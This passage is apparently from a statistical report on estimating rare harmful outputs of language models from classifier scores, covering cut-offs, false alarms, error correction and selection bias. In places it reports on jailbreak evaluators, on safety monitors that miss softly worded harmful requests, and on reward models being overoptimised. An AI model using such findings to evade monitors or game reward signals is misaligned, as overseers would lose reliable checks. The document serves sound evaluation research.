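A high cut-off also magnifies errors in the fit. If the evaluator gets the rate right at a cut-off of 0.5 but overestimates λ by 0.1, the forecast is 20% too low at a cut-off of 0.9 and 37% too low at 0.99.

The choice of cut-off can change which of two models looks safer. In the earlier example with three invented models, model A looks safer than model C at a cut-off of 0.5 but more dangerous at 0.9. The order switches at a score of 0.69, and we can't tell from the scores whether harm begins above or below that point.

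Real results also depend on the cut-off. *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) reports Perspective scores for 2,388 toxic sentences before and after a language model rewrote them more politely. The share scoring above 0.7 fell from 77.8% to 3.7%, a factor of 21. The share above 0.9 fell from 13.4% to 0.3%, a factor of about 45, though only about seven sentences still scored that high.

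### Cut-offs in use

*RealToxicityPrompts* used a Perspective score of 0.5 as its threshold for toxicity. It treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic, which would make a text scoring above 0.5 more likely to be toxic than not.

VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* reports that, according to Jigsaw, most of Perspective's users, including The New York Times, set higher cut-offs, between 0.7 and 0.9. ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes taken from Perspective's documentation, explains that a site with few moderators might hold back only comments that score 0.9 or more. A large publisher might read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the classifier is unsure. The page recommends that researchers who study harassment try 0.7 or 0.9, as moderators do, and that those who filter training data use 0.9 or 0.95, because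 lower cut-offs increase the potential for bias.

The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how the comment system Talk uses a default cut-off of 0.8. A commenter whose comment reaches it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scores too high, a moderator decides. This is a sensible way to handle comments, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time. The cut-off can serve this purpose even if a comment that scores 0.8 isn't harmful.

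Researchers have nevertheless used these numbers to define harm. In one paper, He and colleagues cite Perspective's guidelines for their thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, but use 0.5 when they compare Perspective with other classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues describe cut-offs such as 0.7 as ad hoc and often unreported, and add that published guidance on thresholds was validated only for particular datasets and tasks. For Detoxify, a reply on GitHub describes 0.7 as a good starting point that users can adjust to their tolerance for each kind of error.

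Two papers from 2026 use different cut-offs for the same judge, the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts any answer that scores above 0.5. If the judge returns only the five grades that Angell and colleagues list, both rules count the same answers as harmful, because there is no grade between 0.5 and 0.75. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the score as a number between 0 and 1. If a version of the judge averages over its possible grades, an answer can score 0.6, which is harmful only under the 0.5 cut-off.

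*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six tools for detecting whether a jailbreak has worked. Four of them (HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar and JailMeter) return only yes or no, so users can't change the cut-off. StrongREJECT and JADES return scores. JADES splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and grades how well the response answers each one. Its published cut-offs are 0.25 for partial success and 0.75 for full success.

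JADES and Perspective scores measure different things, so a cut-off of 0.25 on JADES is not necessarily stricter than one of 0.9 on Perspective. A JADES score of 0.25 means roughly that the response supplies a quarter of what the user asked for, which may be enough to do harm if the request was for a weapon, whereas a Perspective score of 0.25 means that most readers would not object to the text.

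### Choosing a cut-off when almost nothing lies above it

An evaluator can set the threshold τ by how serious each kind of error is, by a target for false alarms, or by convention. All three methods work reasonably well for a moderator who sees thousands of flagged comments a week, but a forecaster typically has only a handful of labelled outputs above τ, or none.

Let g(s) be the probability that an output with score s is harmful. Blocking the output is worthwhile if g(s) times the loss from letting harm through exceeds (1 − g(s)) times the loss from blocking something harmless. If the first loss is nine times the second, the operator should block every output with g(s) above 0.1. To find the score where g(s) reaches 0.1, the evaluator has to know g near that cut-off, which requires labelled outputs with scores in that range.

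Even with perfect knowledge of g, this rule can miscount the harmful outputs that a forecast is meant to count. Counting every output above τ gives the right total only if the number of harmless outputs above τ equals the number of harmful ones below it. An operator who blocks at g = 0.1 deliberately accepts many false alarms, and a forecast with the same cut-off would count them all as harm.

Unitary's *How to select thresholds* describes the overall optimum as the cut-off with the fewest false positives and false negatives in total, which treats the two errors as equally bad. If g, the probability that an output with a given score is harmful, rises with the score, that cut-off is where g passes 0.5. If g never reaches 0.5, flagging nothing produces the fewest errors, and the forecast will be zero however many harmful outputs there are.

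Exact calibration doesn't make 0.5 the right cut-off for counting harmful outputs either. Suppose g(s) = s and the tail is exponential with λ = 1 from a score of 0.02 upwards. The number of harmful outputs above 0.02 is then 3.9 times the number of outputs that score above 0.5. Most of the harmful outputs score below 0.5, where each output is unlikely to be harmful but there are many more of them.

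The evaluator can choose the threshold τ by setting a target for false alarms. They label a sample and pick the lowest τ at which, say, no more than 10% of the flagged outputs are harmless. To show this with 95% confidence, they need at least 29 labelled outputs above τ, all of them harmful. If 10% of flagged outputs were harmless, the chance of 29 harmful ones in a row would be 0.9^29, or just under 0.05. If one output in 100,000 scores above τ, finding 29 takes about 2.9 million outputs, and an evaluator with that many has less need to extrapolate.

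The target also ignores harmful outputs that score below τ. These are easy to overlook. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, people labelled only the responses that the judge had scored above 0.5, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on refusals and irrelevant text. This is a reasonable way to study false alarms, but it can't show how much harm the cut-off misses.

Sometimes no cut-off makes a classifier's scores agree well with human judgments. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of incivility. The best F1 score at any cut-off was 0.33.

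A conventional cut-off needs no labels, which is probably why it is common in research. Two laboratories that use the same version of the same classifier and the same τ can compare how often their models produce high scores. But convention is no reason to call those outputs harmful, and the same cut-off may treat similar texts differently. Hartmann and colleagues cite an insult that Perspective scored at 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi, so every cut-off discussed here for Perspective would count it as harmful only in English.

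Choosing the cut-off τ by convention is still the most workable of the three options for a forecast, provided that the evaluator fixes τ before fitting the curve and reports results at several cut-offs, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice. The result is a forecast of high scores, and the evaluator needs evidence about g to call it a harm rate.

### Replacing the cut-off with a curve

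An evaluator who has an estimate of g can do without a cut-off. Each output contributes its own probability of being harmful, and the harm rate is the average of these probabilities over the distribution F of scores:

harm rate = ∫ g(s) dF(s).

The evaluator uses the observed scores for F below u and the fitted tail above u. Applying a cut-off means choosing a g that jumps from 0 to 1 at τ, and adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities means setting g(s) = s. Wu and Resnick (2024) warn against both shortcuts in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, because classifiers are often miscalibrated and users often apply them to texts unlike their training data.

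Wu and Resnick used the approach to estimate how common toxic comments on news topics were in 2022. Crowdworkers labelled a sample of comments from August 2021, and the researchers used the labels to learn how Perspective's scores relate to toxicity. They then scored later comments week by week. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit. At rates like these, a few thousand labelled comments include hundreds of toxic ones, but a forecaster of rare harm doesn't have that many harmful examples.

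In a hypothetical example, one output in 10,000 scores above 0.5, the tail is exponential with λ = 1, and g levels off at 0.6. The table shows the expected numbers per billion outputs.

| Score | Outputs | g | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 57,100 | 0.2 | 11,400 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 31,700 | 0.5 | 15,900 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 10,100 | 0.6 | 6,100 |
| above 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 600 |

The total is about 34,000 harmful outputs. Counting every output above a cut-off τ as harmful would give 100,000 at τ = 0.5, 11,100 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.99. Because g levels off, at least 40% of the outputs above any cut-off are harmless, so raising τ cannot reduce false alarms to 10%.

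The weak point is estimating g at high scores. A test with 10,000 outputs would contain about one that scores above 0.5, and most such tests would contain none above 0.9. If the evaluator has labels only for scores up to 0.9, the last two values of g are guesses. Setting both to 0 lowers the total to 27,300, and setting both to 1 raises it to 38,400. That range is tolerable because few outputs score so high. But for a severe harm that occurs only above 0.9, the forecast could be anywhere from 0 to 11,100.

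Low-scoring outputs can matter even more. The table leaves out the 999.9 million outputs that score below 0.5. If one in 10,000 of those is harmful, they add about 100,000 harmful outputs, three times the total in the table. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes about 30,000 labelled outputs from below 0.5, all of them harmless. The evaluator turned to scores to avoid this sampling, and a cut-off hides the problem by setting g to 0 for these outputs.

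Labels also need a cut-off. Graders for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored responses from 1 to 5, and the study counts a response as harmful at level 3 (partial compliance) or above, even if its instructions would not work. Mu also counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes. If either study had required full compliance, g would be lower wherever some responses comply only partly.

The labels usually come from an older model or another set of prompts, so the evaluator also has to assume that g stays the same on the new outputs. Wu and Resnick show that this assumption can fail even if people would judge every text exactly as before. If two kinds of text get the same score but one is more harmful, g at that score depends on the mix of the two. For example, Detoxify gave the football rant and the murder threat almost the same score, so g at scores near 1 would be different for a model that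 writes more rants and fewer threats.

Alternatively, an evaluator can assume that harmful and harmless outputs each keep the same distribution of scores while the share of harmful outputs changes. This might suit a new model that produces harm less often but in the same style. If the odds of harm fall to a tenth of their old value, a score with a g of 0.6 now has a g of 0.13. An evaluator who kept the old g would forecast between four and five times as much harm at that score as the model produces. Wu and Resnick find that the choice between the two assumptions matters less the better the classifier separates harmful from harmless outputs.

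## When harm is rare, how many high scores are false alarms?

When harmful outputs are rare enough, nearly every output that scores above the harm cut-off is harmless, even if the classifier seldom makes mistakes. If only a handful of outputs among millions are harmful, even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alarms than correct flags. Doctors have the same problem when they screen people without symptoms for a rare disease.

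### The flagged rate and its floor

A classifier flags an output when its score is above the cut-off τ. How often this happens depends on three numbers:

- The prevalence π is the true share of outputs that are harmful.
- The detection rate η is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate φ is the share of harmless outputs that the classifier flags.

Harmful flagged outputs make up a share πη of all outputs, and harmless flagged outputs a share (1 − π)φ. The flagged rate is therefore

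q = πη + (1 − π)φ.

Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. A million outputs then include 10 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 9 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless outputs. The false-alarm share, (1 − π)φ/q, is therefore about 1,000/1,009, or 99.1%.

The same classifier looks excellent where harm is common:

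| Prevalence | Flagged per million | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,900 | 1% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 1,090 | 92% |
| 0.001% | 1,009 | 99% |

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this equation at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of what users see. They point out that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than missed violations do. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by a tenth, but false alarms can make it several times too high.

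Rearranging the equation gives q = φ + π(η − φ). As long as the classifier flags a larger share of harmful outputs than of harmless ones, the flagged rate cannot fall below φ, however safe the model becomes. If a developer made harmful outputs ten times rarer in the example, the number of flagged outputs per million would drop only from 1,009 to 1,001. An evaluator would need about 240 million outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference could come from a drop of less than 1% in φ, which might happen if the new version swears slightly less.

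False alarms also affect a tail fit. If nearly all the outputs above the fitting threshold are harmless, the fitted shape and scale describe the scores of harmless outputs. The curve might correctly forecast that 1,009,000 of a billion outputs will score above τ, but only 9,000 of those would be harmful.

Raising τ helps only if it reduces φ faster than η, because the odds that a flagged output is harmful are

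(π / (1 − π)) · (η / φ).

At a prevalence of one in 100,000, the true positive rate η must be about 100,000 times the false positive rate φ for even half of the flagged outputs to be harmful. If η is 0.9, φ can be no higher than about 9 in a million. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need more than 330,000 harmless outputs without a single flag to show with 95% confidence that φ is that low.

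### What people made of the high scores

The equation implies that false alarms will make up a growing share of the high scores as a model gets safer, unless φ falls as fast as π. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind provided the first clear evidence of this in 2021. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages and tried three ways of making it less toxic, separately and in combination:

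- They removed training documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents.
- They filtered the outputs with a separate toxicity classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first one that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- They used PPLM to steer the model while it wrote.

The automatic metrics improved enormously. After non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 44% for the original model to 1% with all three methods combined.

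The team then asked people to rate the texts. High scores were now so rare that a random sample would have contained very few, so the researchers oversampled them. They aimed for 300 texts per setting, with 15% from the top quarter of Perspective's scale and 15% from the quarter below. They did not raise these shares further because they wanted to spare the annotators from reading more high-scoring texts.

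At least three of the 49 annotators rated each text, choosing from four options much like those in Civil Comments. The researchers dropped the "not sure" ratings and used the share of toxic ratings among the rest.

The raters found far fewer toxic texts among the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 than one would expect from the scores. The gap grew with stronger detoxification, and after the strongest measures most of these high scores were false alarms.

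The order of the highest scores also became uninformative. Within the top quarter of the scale, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.65 for the original model's responses to toxic prompts, but 0.13 for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. For that model's responses to non-toxic prompts, it was −0.33, so texts with higher scores tended to be less toxic according to people. Each correlation probably comes from a few dozen texts, so the exact values mean little.

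There is least evidence for the safest model. With all three methods combined, the researchers had only three texts in the top quarter of the scale to show annotators. The annotators also disagreed fairly often, with agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the instructions did not specify whether quoting a toxic remark counts as toxic. Perspective has also been retrained since 2021, which removed many false alarms.

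The average scores were much more reliable. When Welbl and colleagues reweighted the ratings to correct for the over-representation of high scores, models with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human ratings too. People agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic. The averages can agree despite the false alarms because texts with very high scores are too rare to affect them much. An evaluator could therefore use Perspective to rank these models by average toxicity and still be badly wrong about their most extreme outputs.

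### Identity terms and dialect

Many of the false alarms mentioned a group of people. Only 0.7% of the original model's continuations contained the word "gay", but 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 did. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the figure was 30.2%. The rise for the word "muslim" was similar but smaller, from 3.9% to 11.7%.

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments in which such words often appear in insults, so they can learn to score text higher just because it contains one of them. Filtering the training data removes much of the real abuse, so harmless sentences with these words can make up a larger share of the text that still scores high.

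Some flagged texts with an identity term were toxic, though. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% to be toxic and 34% to be unclear. The false-alarm share could therefore be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

These results also show that φ depends on the texts being scored, although the equation might make it look like a fixed property of the classifier. The filters removed texts that scored high whether or not they were toxic, so they probably reduced φ along with π. The floor can therefore move when a model changes what it writes about.

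The rate of false alarms can also vary with the prompts. Welbl and colleagues gave the filtered model tweets written in African-American English and in white-aligned English. Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American English tweets and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human ratings did not show this difference. They averaged 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the averages.

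### Error rates measured in 2026

Newer evaluators are built on much stronger models, and their developers often check them against human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily jailbreaks get leading models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Its automated evaluator counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response complies with the request, stays relevant to it and contains enough of the harmful content.

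FAR.AI, a research organisation, compared this evaluator with human labels for 600 responses. The evaluator flagged 8 of the 354 harmless responses, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of the 246 harmful ones, or 23.6%. The false-positive rate was highest in chemistry, at 7.6%. In biology, the evaluator flagged none of the 20 harmless responses but missed a third of the harmful ones. With so few harmless responses, the actual false-positive rate in biology could be as high as 16%.

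These error rates may be slightly too low. The team had people reread only the 84 responses on which the evaluator and the first human label disagreed, which could lower the measured rates but hardly raise them. Before the rereading, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

GPT-5.5's results show the floor in practice. The evaluator flagged 2 of its 100 responses, but none of the 100 was harmful. It flagged none of Claude Opus 4.7's 100 responses, so comparing flagged rates would have favoured Claude entirely because of false alarms. People made the same kind of mistake when they first labelled five of GPT-5.5's responses harmful, and a second, blind reading reversed all five.

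In Mu's comparison of six jailbreak evaluators, JADES had the lowest false-positive rate on both sets of human-labelled responses, at 5.8% and 3.9%. The LLM judge from JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but 35% of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Only 73 of the 330 responses in that set were successful jailbreaks. The published figures imply that the judge flagged 30 of the 257 unsuccessful ones, a false-positive rate of 11.7%.

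Other studies fix the false-positive rate in advance and measure how much harm a classifier still catches. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a guard model, Iris, that caught 93.2% of harmful responses when limited to flagging at most 5% of safe ones. The next best model caught 65.7%. DeepSeek's model had almost the same F1 score as Iris for detecting harmful requests (88.5% against 88.8%), but at the 5% limit it caught only 46.6% of them, while Iris caught 78.6%. A classifier with a good overall score can therefore still miss much of the harm at the strict cut-offs needed when harm is rare.

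*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found something similar with a safety classifier that reasoned before answering. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 13.8% of harmful cases with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

The table applies some of these error rates to lower prevalences. The last column gives the number of flagged outputs per harmful flagged output if one output in 100,000 is harmful.

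| Evaluator | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False-alarm share at 10% prevalence | At 1% | Flagged per harmful one at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard's evaluator | 76% | 2.3% | 21% | 75% | 3,000 |
| JADES, second set | 92% | 3.9% | 28% | 81% | 4,200 |
| JailbreakBench's judge, second set | 75% | 11.7% | 58% | 94% | 15,500 |
| Iris, responses | 93% | 5% | 33% | 84% | 5,400 |
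| Safety classifier without reasoning | 40% | 1% | 18% | 71% | 2,500 |

The last column is too pessimistic for everyday use, because most of these rates come from difficult material such as answers to jailbreaks. An evaluator that mistakes vague chemistry for dangerous chemistry will seldom flag ordinary text such as a recipe. But the false-positive rate would still have to fall by roughly the factor in that column for even half of the flagged outputs to be harmful.

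Dobi and colleagues report that most of Pinterest's false alarms are borderline cases that fall just short of breaking a rule. A rise in the flagged rate may therefore still indicate that users are seeing worse material.

### Harmful answers with low scores

A classifier can also miss harm. A calm, accurate answer to a question about making a poison may contain no rude words and get a very low toxicity score. Mu notes that toxicity and moderation classifiers are poorly suited to judging jailbreaks because a harmful answer can use neutral language and a toxic one can fail to answer the question.

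Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short texts to expose such errors in Perspective. A blackmailer's offer to keep a secret in return for obedience scored 0.12. A sexual remark about a woman's dress scored 0.23, although the three researchers' own ratings averaged 0.85. An admiring remark about a surfer scored 0.67, apparently because it contained the word "freaking", and Perspective rated all 18 harmless texts with swear words as toxic. The researchers wrote most of the texts to defeat the classifier and kept many because they succeeded, so the results don't measure how common these errors are. They show that harmless texts can score much higher than harmful ones.

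Guard models can also miss harmful requests that are softly worded. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of bluntly worded harmful requests but only 15% of softly worded ones. The tested model was also most likely to answer the softly worded requests.

False alarms can make a forecast of total harm too high while missed harm makes the forecast for one kind of harm too low. In the example with 10 harmful outputs per million, suppose nine are abusive replies and one is a calm set of instructions for making a poison. The classifier flags every abusive reply and never flags the instructions, so η is still 0.9. In a billion outputs, it will flag 1,009,000, about a hundred times the true number of harmful outputs, but none of the 1,000 sets of poison instructions.

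The two errors don't offset each other, because they concern different texts. If the poison instructions became ten times as common, the flagged rate would hardly change. The instructions score below the fitting threshold, so they would not affect the shape of the tail either. Reading every flagged output would not uncover them.

Which error dominates the total depends on the prevalence. The flagged rate equals the true rate only when

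π = φ / (φ + 1 − η),

which is about 1% for the classifier in the example. Below that, the flagged rate is too high, and above it, too low. Timm and colleagues work at the upper end, because they call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject. With their evaluator's average error rates, a jailbreak that really worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73% and would miss the mark. They acknowledge that there may be more successful jailbreaks than they counted.

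### Solving for the true rate

An evaluator who knows η and φ can work backwards from the flagged rate. Solving the equation for π gives

π = (q − φ) / (η − φ).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. With the example's numbers, the correction gives exactly one in 100,000, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate φ from a limited number of labelled outputs.

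*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects for test errors in a survey of HIV among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 participants, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The only data on the test's false positives came from 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true prevalence could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.

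The problem is much worse for rare harm. Suppose the evaluator measures the flagged rate in the example perfectly, at 1,009 per million, and labels 10,000 harmless outputs to estimate φ. The classifier should flag about 10 of them. If it flags 9, the estimate of φ is 0.0009, and the corrected prevalence is 121 per million, twelve times the true value. If it flags 11, the corrected prevalence is −101 per million. By chance alone, the count will often differ from 10 by three or more.

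This happens because the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. An error of δ in φ changes the estimate of π by about δ/(η − φ), so the result is useless once the uncertainty in φ is larger than π. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the correction often gives negative prevalences and that its simplest version treats the test's error rates as known exactly. Replacing a negative estimate with zero adds no information, although it makes the estimate look more sensible.

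A flagged rate of zero is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one case it flagged nothing. If the false-positive rate is zero, the correction gives a prevalence of zero whatever the detection rate, even though a judge this weak could easily have missed many failures.

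The error rates also have to apply to the model under test. Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator can reuse them on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that this condition can fail badly. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, η − φ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. A comparison of the two models in biology that used shared error rates confidently ranked them in the wrong order.

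When harm is rare, much smaller differences of this kind distort the estimate. If φ is 0.00101 for a new model and the evaluator corrects with the old value of 0.001, the estimated prevalence is twice the true one.

The correction works well when harm is common compared with false alarms. Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates from a random part of each day's sample and apply the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, φ is 99% of the flagged rate.

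More labels would help, but the number required is enormous. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² · φ(1 − φ)/m₀ + π² · η(1 − η)/m₁] / (η − φ)²,

where n is the number of scored outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs with human labels. Scoring more outputs shrinks only the first term. The last term is tiny when π is small, so the standard error comes down to about √(φ/m₀)/(η − φ). Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be acceptable for a benchmark where a model gets half the answers right, but it is 10,000 times the prevalence in the example here.

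To make the standard error as small as that prevalence, the evaluator would need about 12 million labelled harmless outputs. A random sample of that size would also contain about 120 harmful outputs, and counting them would give the prevalence to within about 20% without a classifier.

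## What happens when outputs are selected for high scores?

An output can get an extreme score because it is extremely harmful or because the classifier greatly overestimates its harm. Evaluators who select the highest-scoring outputs get both kinds, so the classifier's errors on these outputs are larger than its usual errors. Tail fits, expected maximum toxicity and tests that try each request thousands of times all select outputs this way.

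### How selection inflates scores

Write the logit of the score as S = H + E, where H is how harmful the output really is, measured on the same scale, and E is the classifier's error. Suppose H and E are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_H and σ_E, and that the errors average zero. The outputs that score s then have an average harm of

μ + (σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_E²)) · (s − μ),

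where μ is the average harm of all outputs. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from harm. If harm and error vary equally, it is one half. An output that scores 6 points above average is then, on average, only 3 points more harmful than average, and the other 3 points are error.

Suppose μ is zero and harm and error both have a standard deviation of 1. For a score of 6, harm and error must add up to 6. A harm of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a harm of 6 with no error, because two fairly unusual values occurring together are much more likely than one extremely unusual value.

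The gap between an output's score and its average harm widens as scores get rarer. In this example, an output with a score in the top one in 100 is, on the threshold of that group, about as harmful on average as an output ranked one in 20 by harm. At the one-in-a-million score threshold, the average harm matches that of an output ranked one in 2,600.

An evaluator who knew σ_H and σ_E could use the formula to correct every score. The corrected scores would be right on average at every level, but a forecast based on them would err in the opposite direction. The table shows the number of outputs per billion in the same example.

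| Level | Outputs with this much harm or more | Raw scores this high | Corrected scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350,000 | 16,900,000 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 31,700 | 2,340,000 | 8 |
| 5 | 287 | 203,000 | 0 |

The corrected scores are too low for the most harmful outputs because each score is an average over outputs that differ in harm. Most outputs with a harm of 5 have a much lower corrected score, since text that the classifier rates as moderately harmful is so much more common than text it rates as extremely harmful. Calibration alone is therefore not enough to forecast severity. The evaluator also needs to know how much harm varies among outputs with the same score.

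Selection can also make two equally harmful models look very different. Suppose the classifier's errors vary more on one model, perhaps because it writes more fiction, so that σ_E is 1.5 for that model and 1 for the other. If one in 10,000 of the other model's outputs scores above the cut-off, nearly 18 in 10,000 of the fiction-writing model's outputs do. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the fiction-writing model is far more dangerous.

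### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choosing between investments or projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short by 0.85 on average.

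Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. This bias is sizeable given that the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

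The bias grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options. Expected maximum toxicity uses a similar number, taking the highest score among 25 outputs per prompt. If all 25 were equally harmful, the highest score would still exceed their true level by about two standard deviations of the classifier's error. With 10,000 equally harmful outputs, the excess would be about 3.9 standard deviations.

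The same mathematics appears in auctions. A reader commenting on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, describes firms bidding for a contract. The lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and will probably lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse, and someone replying to the comment agrees that its structure is similar to that of the optimizer's curse.

Smith and Winkler propose revising each estimate with Bayes' rule before choosing, using a prior distribution that describes how the true values vary. When the true values and errors are normally distributed, this gives the formula above. The method works well for someone who is choosing a project and wants to know what the chosen option is worth. It is harder to use in forecasts of rare harm, because the prior has to describe how common the most harmful outputs are, which is what the forecast is meant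 to establish.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

If a classifier's errors are normally distributed, a higher score means more harm on average, but if they are heavy-tailed, extreme scores may carry almost no information about harm. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved results of both kinds in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of reward models, which developers use to train chatbots by scoring the quality of their responses. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their mathematics applies equally to a harm score, with harm in place of quality.

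Two of their theorems concern outputs selected for scoring above a threshold t, when error is independent of harm:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of harm is sufficiently lighter, the average harm of the selected outputs approaches the average harm of all outputs as t rises. (The theorem requires a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, which the common heavy-tailed distributions have.)
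- If the tail of the error is lighter than every exponential tail and harm has no upper limit, the average harm of the selected outputs grows without limit.

An exponential error is a case between those the two theorems cover. The table shows the average harm at three scores when harm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1.

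| Distribution of the error | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Exponential in both directions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the classifier's errors follow an exponential distribution, each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, while each extra point of harm is rarer by a growing factor. Above a certain score, any further increase therefore comes entirely from error, and average harm levels off. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the outputs with the highest scores are less harmful on average than those with fairly high scores, because the highest scores are most likely due to a single huge error.

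Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models to see which case applies. The smaller model's rewards for random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were the larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The shape of the larger model's distribution for random strings was ambiguous. Rewards combine quality and error, so the experiment did not measure the errors themselves. Kwa and colleagues regard light-tailed rewards as a strong indication of light-tailed errors, but not as proof.

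The same inference is possible for harm scores. Zhou's logits had light tails, and a heavy-tailed error independent of harm would have made them heavy-tailed. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for Detoxify on those outputs. But the theorem about light tails requires an error tail lighter than every exponential, which Zhou's data can't establish. This requirement matters because, in the table, average harm doubles between scores of 5 and 10 when the error is normal but stays the same when it is exponential.

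### Errors that depend on the text

Both theorems assume that the size of the error does not depend on how harmful the text is. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice, and they give an example to show how much the results depend on it. In the example, harm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with harm between −1 and 1, and is zero for all other outputs. This classifier is unbiased at every level of harm, its errors have light tails, and it is perfectly accurate on the most harmful outputs. Yet the average harm of outputs that score above a threshold approaches zero as the threshold rises.

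Most outputs with high scores are ordinary outputs that the classifier has scored too high, because ordinary outputs are common and their scores can have large errors, while extreme outputs are very rare. In this example, about 0.5% of outputs score above 5, and only about one in 19,000 of those has a harm above 5. Testing the classifier on a collection of very harmful texts would not reveal this problem.

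Harm classifiers probably have errors of this general kind, since swear words and identity terms can give harmless sentences very high scores.

In earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, optimising responses hard for a small reward model's score eventually made them worse. That should not happen if the model's errors are light-tailed and independent of response quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains the result, though they mention other possibilities, such as heavy-tailed errors in the reward models.

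### A good correlation can fail in the tail

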